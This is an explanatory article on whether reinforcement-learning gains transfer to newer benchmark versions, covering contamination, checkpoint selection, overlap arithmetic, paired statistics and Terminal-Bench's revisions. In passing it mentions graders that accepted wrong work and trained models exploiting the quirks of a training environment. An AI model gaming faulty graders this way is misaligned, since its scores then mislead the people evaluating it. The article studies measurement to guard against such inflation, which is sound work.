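# Do reinforcement-learning gains carry over to a newer version of a benchmark? Transfer, train-test overlap and benchmark drift

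## What is claimed when a reinforcement-learning gain is said to transfer to a newer benchmark version?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on the code. They usually report the result as a higher score on a benchmark, a published set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method.

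Benchmarks change as contests publish new problems every year, maintainers correct faulty tasks, and harder collections replace those that the best models have nearly solved. When a model trained on tasks resembling one version also scores higher on the next, its developers may say that the gain transfers. This can mean anything from solving lightly edited copies of the same tasks to having become a better programmer.

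In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly downloadable coding model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The share of tasks it solved on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on version 2.1, from 1.4% to 12.1% on version 3, and from zero to 7.6% on version 4. Each rise supports a different conclusion because the three versions relate differently to one another and to the training.

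### One round of training

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. It also describes the simplest form of the reward, a fixed number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the checking program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For contest programming, it runs the model's code against a set of test cases, as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In agentic tasks, the model issues commands and reads the results over many turns, and tests then check the state it has left behind.

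Many current recipes do not use the raw score directly. They compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same task, an idea that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one task and receives the rewards $r_1$ to $r_8$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

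where "std" is the standard deviation. If two attempts pass and receive 1 while six fail and receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the words of the passing attempts become slightly more probable and those of the failing attempts slightly less. It limits how far a single update can move those probabilities, and some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The adjusted model then makes new attempts at other tasks, and the round begins again. For one of its models DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question.

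When all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with pass-or-fail rewards, this happens in 43% of groups of eight if the model passes the task one time in ten, and in 66% if it passes one time in twenty. They therefore gave partial credit, so an attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but gave no reward if the attempt broke something that had worked before. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, instead selected tasks. They ran four attempts at each of 1,376 terminal tasks, got the same result all four times on 61% of them, and kept for training only tasks with both successes and failures. Under both methods, the model learns most from tasks it can solve partly or only some of the time.

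The formula does not account for why an attempt passed, so the advantage is positive whether the model used a sound method, a habit that happens to suit the format of these tasks, or a half-remembered answer. A rising reward during training can therefore reflect very different kinds of learning, and developers use tasks outside the training set to tell them apart.

### What the score measures

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt. Since a language model samples its output, one attempt is partly luck, and evaluators often make $k$ attempts at each task and average them:

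$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not; the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 64 attempts per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly contest for high-school students. *AIPO* (2026), which presents another method of training models to reason, uses 16 because each year's AIME set has only 30 problems. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem's score, but with only 30 problems, reliably solving one more still raises the benchmark score by 3.3 percentage points.

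The gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's score on the same tasks under the same conditions, in percentage points. The starting model is the model just before reinforcement learning, and it may already have had several other kinds of training.

A gain can be evidence about unseen tasks only if the developers keep some tasks out of training. Many benchmarks come in splits for this purpose. *Tulu 3*, for example, trained on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and evaluated on the separate test split. Developers use a third split, called the validation or development split, to make decisions while they are still working on the model. Contamination occurs when test tasks or their solutions are in the data the model learned from.

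### Three kinds of later version

A benchmark version is a dated release with its own tasks, graders and running conditions, and "newer version" can mean three quite different things.

A fresh draw consists of new tasks from the same source. AIME 2026 is a fresh draw relative to AIME 2025, as are the problems added in each release of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-programming problems. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on a variant of RLVR, tests on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and the 175 problems new in LiveCodeBench's sixth release. No task carries over, so a memorised answer to an old problem is of no direct use. If the gain persists on the new problems, the training has improved the model on this type of problem and not just on the published examples. The starting model also needs a score on the new problems, because one year's exam can be easier than another's.

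A repaired version of a benchmark keeps most of the tasks and corrects or removes the faulty ones. Terminal-Bench 4 is version 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 fixed, which leaves 66 tasks, 47 of them unchanged. If a gain transfers between the two versions, it did not depend on the faults, such as a grader that accepted wrong work. Transfer provides very little evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks, since a model that had memorised version 3 would also do well on version 4. Mehta and colleagues therefore treat the two versions as one set of tasks in their statistical tests.

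A harder replacement keeps the benchmark's name and general format but makes the tasks more demanding. Terminal-Bench 3 has longer tasks than version 2.1 and spreads them over seven domains, including hardware and media. Before the extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code solved two-thirds of the tasks in version 2.1 and one of 74 in version 3. A gain on version 3 would mean that the training taught the model something that still helps on longer, less familiar tasks, which is much more than the other two kinds of version can show. The absence of a gain would be harder to interpret, because a model that completes one task in 74 could improve considerably at parts of each task without completing any more of them. Comparing gains between versions that differ so much in difficulty also requires careful arithmetic.

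### Where information about the test can enter

Transfer is only interesting if the model met the newer version as a stranger. Test information can reach it at four stages.

The earliest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where contest problems circulate with their solutions. DeepSeek searched its data for runs of ten words that also occurred in test questions or reference solutions, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a paraphrased test item would survive this filter, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected. Leaks late in pretraining may matter most. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of language models, describes concentrating filtering on the later phases, citing evidence that memorisation is strongest near the end of training.

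A leak of test items into pretraining data can inflate a measured reinforcement-learning gain, even though the starting model and the trained model share the leak. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pretraining of four small models, of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. For one version of each model, they mixed five copies of the test items from GSM8K and a Python benchmark into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones. After reinforcement learning on uncontaminated tasks, the contaminated models led by more than two percentage points on the leaked benchmarks. Subtracting the starting score therefore did not remove the leak's effect from the gain. The size of the effect may be different elsewhere,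 since these were small models and the leak was artificial.

Supervised fine-tuning, which often follows pretraining, teaches the model to imitate worked examples. If a test item is among those examples, the model trains on its solution. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining and fine-tuning have essentially the same objective, which is to raise the probability of the text in the training data.

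In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own text and receives only a score. If a test task ends up in the training data, the model may never see a solution, but it still practises on a task that will later be used to evaluate it. Its attempts are graded against the answer key, and training reinforces whichever approach led to the right answer.

The last stage is easy to overlook because it involves no training data. During a run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the scores of these checkpoints vary partly by chance. If the developers pick the checkpoint that does best on the test, or use the test to tune their settings, some of the reported gain will be due to chance. It is safer to make these choices using other tasks. The *Tulu 3* developers examined a checkpoint every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a development set.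 The *AIPO* developers chose theirs using tasks held out from the training data. Mehta and colleagues decided in advance to report the final checkpoint, and tuned no settings on any benchmark.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* takes its main results from whichever checkpoint had the best average on the same test suites that it reports. The paper also recomputes the results under other selection rules, and choosing peaks instead of a fixed length of training added 1.7 to 2.0 points on average. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that reusing the selection items for evaluation can overstate the improvement. Testing on problems released after the training data was collected rules out contamination from that data, but it does not remove this selection effect. The AIME 2026 problems in the first paper are newer than the models it trained,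 so the models cannot have memorised them in pretraining, but scores on those problems still affected which checkpoint was reported.

### Four claims in one word

"The gain transfers" can stand for at least four claims, and evidence for a narrow one often ends up supporting a broad one.

The narrowest claim is that the model has become better on the items in the original benchmark. A gain on a repaired version of the benchmark mostly shows the same thing, because most of the items are the same.

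A somewhat larger claim is that the model is better on this benchmark, including on tasks that were not in its training data. Held-out test splits and newly drawn tasks can test this claim. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, training on each of three types of task raised the score on the corresponding test set.

A still broader claim is that the model is better at this kind of work, whichever benchmark measures it. *DeepSeekMath* offers an early example. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Scores on those two benchmarks rose by about five points each, and scores on two Chinese-language mathematics benchmarks rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. A harder replacement benchmark can also support this claim, provided its tasks really are different.

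The broadest claim is that the model is better in general. The evidence for this is mixed, even in papers that report large gains. In *Tulu 3*, the average over all evaluations did not reliably rise with scores on the targeted tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning stage raised the AIME 2024 score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on ArenaHard, where another model judges the quality of chat replies, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side effects that a benchmark score can miss, such as declining questions less readily and poorer calibration, meaning a worse match between confidence and accuracy. It recommends treating gains in "reasoning" as provisional until developers control for these effects.

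Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred in their case, rather than knowledge of any domain. The rise on Terminal-Bench 3 gives some support to this claim about a kind of work, since the tasks were harder than those of version 2.1 and appeared only after the team had collected its training data. The rise on Terminal-Bench 4 adds little support, because nearly three-quarters of its tasks are repeated from version 3. As evidence that the model's habits had changed, the team relied on reading its working on tasks that it newly solved, which leaves out the tasks where the training made no difference.

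## How is transfer between versions measured, and how do overlap and version changes distort the result?

A transfer claim is about two models and two versions of a benchmark, so checking it takes four scores. The starting model needs a score on the old version and one on the new, and so does the trained model. With $S$ for the starting model's score and $T$ for the trained model's, the two gains are

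$$G_{\text{old}} = T_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{new}}$$

$G_{\text{new}}$ shows whether the training helped on the new version at all. Comparing it with $G_{\text{old}}$ shows whether the help shrank, held or grew.

### When one of the four scores is missing

The score that does most damage by its absence is $S_{\text{new}}$, the starting model's score on the new version. It is also easy to skip, because the starting model often has a published score on the old version already. A developer who uses that score instead calculates

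$$T_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = (T_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{new}}) + (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})$$

The first bracket is the gain. The second is the change in the starting model's score between versions, which has nothing to do with training, since the starting model is the same in both. Depending on its sign, it can hide a gain or manufacture one. All figures in this table are invented:

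| New version is | Starting model, old | Starting model, new | Trained model, new | Trained (new) minus starting (old) | Gain on new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 50% | 30% | 44% | −6 points | +14 points |
| Repaired | 50% | 58% | 60% | +10 points | +2 points |

In the first row, training added 14 points, because the starting model scores 30% on the harder tasks and the trained model scores 44%. The careless comparison, 44 against 50, makes the model look worse after training. In the second row, training added 2 points. Maintainers had also fixed tasks that nobody could pass, which alone raised the starting model's score by 8 points, so the careless comparison shows a gain of 10.

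Without the trained model's score on the old version, a study can measure the gain on the new version but can't show whether it is smaller than the gain on the old one. This comparison matters most for repaired benchmarks. If training added 14 points on the faulty tasks but only 4 on the same tasks after repair, most of the original gain depended on the faults.

Li and colleagues report scores before and after training on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its revision, version 2.1, for several models that they trained on terminal tasks. Their own training method raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 25.9% to 37.8% on version 2.0 and from 26.4% to 37.9% on version 2.1, so the gain was nearly the same on both. A smaller model trained with ordinary GRPO gained 0.9 points on version 2.0 but 7.3 on version 2.1, partly because the starting model's score fell from 14.0% to 10.6% between the versions.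 The repairs probably did not cause that fall, since the starting scores in the other three settings rose slightly. When the team repeated the evaluation of this starting model, its scores had a standard deviation of two to three points, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

If two versions differ greatly in difficulty, even precise scores from before and after training on both do not settle whether a gain "held". The model that Mehta and colleagues trained gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 10.7 on version 3, which look like similar amounts. The gains are 45% and 11% of the tasks that the starting model failed, and about 0.2 and 8 times its starting score. Each of these scales is defensible, but which gain is larger depends on the scale used. A statement such as "three-quarters of the gain transferred" therefore partly reflects the choice of scale.

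### When some of the new version's tasks were in the training data

A new version often keeps some old tasks, and some of those may have been among the tasks the model trained on. The headline gain, meaning the gain over all tasks of the new version, then mixes two quantities. If a share $w$ of the tasks is carried over and the rest is new,

$$G_{\text{headline}} = w\,G_{\text{carried}} + (1-w)\,G_{\text{fresh}}$$

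where $G_{\text{carried}}$ is the gain on carried-over tasks and $G_{\text{fresh}}$ the gain on new ones. Repaired tasks, if there are any, add a third term with its own share.

Take an invented version with 100 tasks, of which 40 are carried over and all 40 were in the training data:

| Tasks | Number | Starting model solves | Trained model solves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over, in the training data | 40 | 12 (30%) | 28 (70%) | +40 points |
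| New | 60 | 18 (30%) | 21 (35%) | +5 points |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 49 (49%) | +19 points |

The overall gain is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 19 points, nearly four times the 5-point gain on tasks the model had not practised. The 5-point gain is the better estimate of how much the model has improved on unfamiliar work.

The headline figure also depends on how many old tasks the maintainers kept. If the next version carried over 20 such tasks instead of 40, and both underlying gains stayed the same, the headline figure would drop to 12 points. Transfer would seem to be fading even though the model hadn't changed.

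A reader cannot work out the gain on each group of tasks from the overall scores alone. Suppose a developer publishes only the overall scores, 30% before training and 49% after, and the fact that 40 of the 100 tasks overlapped. If the starting model solved 30% of both groups, the gain on the overlapping tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 70 points, and the gain on the new tasks correspondingly anywhere from +32 to −15 points. Reporting the groups separately removes this ambiguity and requires no further testing, because the evaluator has already scored every task.

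Separate results are reliable only if the tasks are sorted correctly. The example assumes that the evaluator knows which tasks were in training and that no "new" task is an old one reworded. A carried-over task that was never in the training data counts as unseen for this purpose, even though it provides little evidence of how novel the new version is.

### How much a gain of 5 points on 60 tasks is worth

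The 5 points rest on three tasks, 21 solved instead of 18. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks and asks how far the result might have moved with a different sample. For two independent sets of pass-or-fail results, the standard error of the difference in this example is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{60} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{60}} \approx 0.085$$

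or 8.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 17 points. The gain on new tasks is thus somewhere between −12 and +22. Training may have helped a great deal, or done harm.

The same calculation for the headline gain gives 19 ± 13 points, which excludes zero. A developer could therefore correctly report a statistically significant gain on the new version while having almost no evidence about its new tasks.

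The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the two sets of results are not really independent. Both models attempted the same 60 tasks, and one model grew out of the other, so they will tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. A paired analysis uses this. It takes the difference between the models on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. In Miller's notation, with $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the two models' expected scores on a task and $n$ for the number of tasks,

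$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

The more the same tasks are easy for both models, the larger the covariance and the smaller the remaining uncertainty. Mehta and colleagues did not pair their runs, and they note that this makes their intervals conservative if the two models' results on a task are positively correlated.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for results that are simply right or wrong. Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a tutorial, recommends it over comparing two proportions as if they came from separate samples. It ignores every task on which both models passed or both failed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the trained model solved and $c$ the number that only the starting model solved. If training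 made no difference, each of these $b + c$ tasks was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets it out, asks how often $b + c$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. When the counts are large, evaluators can use an approximation, given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026):

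$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the invented example, $b - c$ must be 3, but $b$ and $c$ can't be determined from the two totals alone. If the trained model kept all 18 old successes and added three, then $b = 3$, $c = 0$, and the paired margin is a little under 6 points, down from 17. If it gained eleven tasks and lost eight, the margin is about 14 points. The scores are the same in both cases, but the first looks like a small, steady improvement and the second like two noisy runs.

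Neither pattern is statistically significant. Three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the exact test gives $p = 0.25$ for the first pattern, and it gives about 0.65 for the second. To reach significance, the trained model would need six newly solved tasks if it lost none, a gain of 10 points, or twenty if it lost eight. Pairing makes much better use of the 60 tasks, but the sample is still small. Miller calculates, under illustrative assumptions, that detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time requires about 970 questions.

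Comparing the gains on two versions is even harder. If each gain has a margin of error of 17 points and the versions share no tasks, the difference between the gains has a margin of about 24 points. With benchmarks of this size, a drop in the gain from the old version to the new one will rarely be distinguishable from chance.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

Part of the uncertainty comes from luck in a single attempt, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise, and points out that which of them matters depends on the claim. Only prediction noise matters for the claim that a model is better on these particular tasks, but both matter for claims about its underlying ability.

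Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark has 198 questions and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. The difference must be at least 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, or 7.5 points with ten. For 60 tasks, the same formula and assumptions give about 24 points with one run, 14 with ten and 12 with an unlimited number. Those assumptions include only a moderate correlation between the two models. A starting model and its trained successor may well agree more than that, which would lower these figures, but there would still be a minimum that only more tasks could lower further.

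Ten runs on 60 tasks produce 600 results, but treating them as 600 separate tasks makes the margin of error far too small. The evaluator should first average the runs for each task and then calculate the standard error over the 60 averages. Treating related questions as independent causes the same problem. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

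The number of runs needed depends on the benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* recommends at least three. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, recommend at least ten on small sets such as the 30-problem mathematics contests, where chance can change a single run's score by several points.

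A null test, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), compares two samples from the same model. To check a transfer claim this way, the evaluator would run the starting model twice on the new version and subtract one score from the other. Because no training separates the runs, the difference should be near zero, but it often is not. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such analyses, notes that a model's scores can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. A training gain no larger than these differences is not yet evidence of transfer.

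### Keeping the conditions the same

More runs do not fix a comparison between two models tested under different conditions, because averaging does not remove the error those differences cause. In agentic tests, the most important condition is the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and control loop. In mathematics tests, it is more often the prompt, the limit on answer length, or the code that extracts the final answer.

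Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most of them reported scores for the starting models that were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when properly evaluated. Likely causes included a wrong prompt format or an answer cut off at the length limit. If training mainly teaches a model to cope with a badly chosen format, the gain disappears when the prompt is fixed.

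Using a published score in place of a fresh run can distort a measured gain, even if the score comes from a careful source. Mehta and colleagues found that their starting model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, against 31.0% on the public leaderboard with the same harness. They used the higher figure as their baseline, which made their gain smaller. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compared published scores of trained models with its own standardised runs and found that the published scores ranged from 6.4 points lower to 15.8 points higher. Some of the sources had used other metrics or sampling settings, so the differences are not necessarily mistakes.

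Hardware and software also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, and its score on a 30-problem contest varied by up to 8 points. When they changed only the evaluation program, one model scored 26.6% with both programs, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. A correction factor measured on one model would therefore not have worked for the other.

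Running both models on one system with one harness rules all this out as an explanation for the gain, but it does not make the comparison fair in every sense. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks, because one shared setting may suit one model better than the other. Identical settings isolate the effect of changing the model's parameters, while individually tuned settings are better for finding out whether training achieved anything that a good prompt would not have. The tuning has to use tasks outside the test, because otherwise it also fits the model to the test.

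With a fixed harness, the trained model may also score higher merely because it has got used to that harness. If training and testing use the same one, the trained model has had thousands of attempts at using its tools that the starting model hasn't had. Also testing both models with an unfamiliar harness can separate improvement on the tasks from improvement in using the tools.

### Choosing the checkpoint beforehand

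Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the measured gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten checkpoints are equally good and that chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 4.6 points above the checkpoints' true level. The starting model is a single checkpoint, so its score isn't inflated this way, and the measured gain is on average 4.6 points too high.

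The direction of the error depends on which version the developers used to choose a checkpoint. If they chose the one that did best on the old version, the gain on that version is inflated but the gain on new tasks is not, so transfer looks worse than it was. Tasks carried over from the old version also inflate the new version's gain somewhat. If they chose the checkpoint by its score on the new version, transfer looks better than it was. If they chose a checkpoint separately for each version, the two gains belong to different models.

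*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tested this last practice. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised scores by about half a point on average, compared with choosing one checkpoint by its overall average. The largest leads in the paper held under every selection rule, but several differences of less than a point reversed. The paper notes that most work in the field does not state its selection rule.

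*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures the effect more directly. It splits the test items into two halves, chooses a checkpoint on one half and scores it on both. The selection effect is the extra gain on the half used for choosing. The paper adds that choosing a checkpoint without the answers, based only on how far checkpoints agree in their responses, still uses the test prompts and so is not fully independent of the test.

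Fixing the checkpoint in advance, or choosing it on separate tasks, removes this error. Neither method helps if the developers tried five training recipes and published the one with the best test score, because they still used the test to select the recipe.

### A related benchmark as a control

Even with all of this in place, a gain on new tasks may only show that the model has become better at handling one benchmark. New tasks from the same source usually share the old tasks' templates, grader and phrasing. Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, similarly argues that a model that has learned to exploit the quirks of a training environment will also do well on held-out tasks from that environment.

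A control benchmark tests the same skill with tasks from another source. Without one, a gain on unseen items from the original benchmark can be mistaken for a broader improvement in that skill. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, into halves and fine-tuned a model on reworded or exact copies of one half. They used supervised training on worked answers, not reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, but it did not rise on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective. They use the term shallow generalisation for a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks.

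The control must be able to show a gain, and the evidence here is weaker than it looks. The model scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. For a set of logic puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues used a control of science questions, which test a quite different skill. They acknowledge both problems. In a good control, the starting model would score well away from zero, chance and full marks, and experts would expect the same ability to help.

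A gain on a suitable control makes it unlikely that the model has learned only the conventions of one benchmark, but the gain could still come from a habit that raises scores on almost any test, such as always finishing with an answer in the expected format. Researchers can check for this by testing the starting model with a prompt that asks for that format.

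## What changes when a benchmark is updated?

Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks on which Mehta and colleagues measured their gains, went through five releases in fifteen months. Some releases replaced the tasks and others repaired them, and the version number does not reliably indicate which. SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, has also had successors that later turned out to have serious faults of their own.

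### Five releases of Terminal-Bench

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a prepared computing environment, a reference solution, tests that inspect the finished work, and limits on time and hardware. A new version can change any of these, or the list of tasks itself. The dates and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a page that tracks the benchmark:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
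|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set with more thorough checks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks fewer, repairs to 19, longer time limits |

*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives two reasons for replacing the first version: models had improved, and users had found faults in the tasks. One task involved downloading a video from YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. According to Snorkel AI, the maintainers dropped that task and some of the easiest ones.

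The release pages do not state how many of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 came from version 1.0, but at least one task name appears in both. The Terminal-Bench launch announcement describes a task called Raman fitting, in which the agent fits two peaks in a light spectrum, and *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists raman-fitting among the tasks of version 2.0. Version 2.0 could also have drawn on more than the original 80 tasks, because the Terminal-Bench registry includes a later pre-release set of 247. A developer who trained a model on tasks from the first version therefore has to compare the task lists before assuming that the model has seen none of the tasks in the second.

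The same caution applies to version 3.0, although its makers built it as a new set. The task list in Shaw (2026), *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, includes gpt2-codegolf, which is also the name of a task in version 2.0, and html-js-filter, whose name closely resembles the older filter-js-from-html. Agents rarely solved either of the older tasks, so the maintainers had good reason to keep them. A shared name does not prove that a task is unchanged, and two tasks out of 74 would have little effect on the overall score.

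### The faults behind version 2.1

Before releasing version 2.0, the maintainers reviewed its tasks by hand and with language models, and looked for ways to cheat the tests. Within months, users had still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed. One AI agent gathered the evidence on each task, including user reports and records of earlier attempts. Another diagnosed the defect and drafted a repair, and a third reran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers made the final decisions and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

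The choice of which tasks to repair depended a good deal on the maintainers' judgement. They repaired only 57% of the tasks that the automated audit flagged, and the audit had flagged 71% of the tasks they repaired. The 28 repaired tasks are therefore the ones the maintainers decided to change, and some faults may remain.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. The most extreme case is polyglot-c-py, named for a program that is valid in both C and Python. Its tests had been rejecting valid solutions, and after the maintainers changed them, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80%. Twelve tasks had drifted, meaning they depended on outside resources, such as software packages or websites, that changed after release. In eight tasks the environment was faulty, for instance because memory or time limits were too tight for a correct solution to finish reliably.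 Some tasks had several defects, so these counts overlap. The classification is also partly a matter of opinion, and the release note by Terminal-Bench (2026) counts only nine drifted tasks.

Repairs can also lower a score. In the overfull-hbox task, a broken environment left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, and they passed work that the repaired tests reject. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Across all 28 tasks, pass rates rose on 17, fell on 10 and did not change on one, though several of the falls are small enough to be due to chance.

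Based on the per-task pass rates in the paper, the repairs raised the average agent's benchmark score by about 4.2 points. Most of that gain, 3.4 points, came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%.

Two fixes for the same fault can also leave a task at different levels of difficulty. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier published its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where an instruction and a test did not match, Z.ai edited the instruction to state what the test checks, which gives the agent part of the solution. For version 2.1, the maintainers more often changed the test so that it accepts any correct solution. Scores on the two editions are therefore not interchangeable, even though both started from the same 89 tasks.

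### Why stable ranks do not make scores comparable

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model in a particular harness, on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, with the largest increase going to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. The order of the agents barely changed. To measure this, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties,

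$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moved. The result was 0.958. For 19 agents, this means that the squared moves add up to about 48, and no agent moved more than three places.

Both versions will therefore usually rank two clearly separated agents in the same order. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because 61 of the 89 tasks had not changed.

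The formula contains no scores, only places. If every agent had gained exactly 12 points, or lost half its score, $\rho$ would be 1. A comparison between an old score and a new one depends on precisely the information that the formula leaves out. The next release makes this obvious, because the Terminal-Bench team published results for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Difference |
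|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | −50.0 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | −61.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | −57.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | −57.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | −61.4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | −60.0 points |

All six models scored at least 50 points lower on the newer version, although they had not lost any ability. The rank correlation between the two versions is still 0.77, but the gaps between models changed. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on the older version and by 12.7 on the newer one.

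A formula that converts old scores to new ones can be wrong for a single model by more than the size of the correction. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to their 19 agents, which predicts the score on version 2.1 by multiplying the score on version 2.0 by 1.04 and adding 2.1 points. For an agent with 60% on the older version, the line predicts about 64.5% on the newer one, a rise of 4.5 points. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents, both below 40%, scored lower on the repaired version 2.1 than on the faulty version 2.0.

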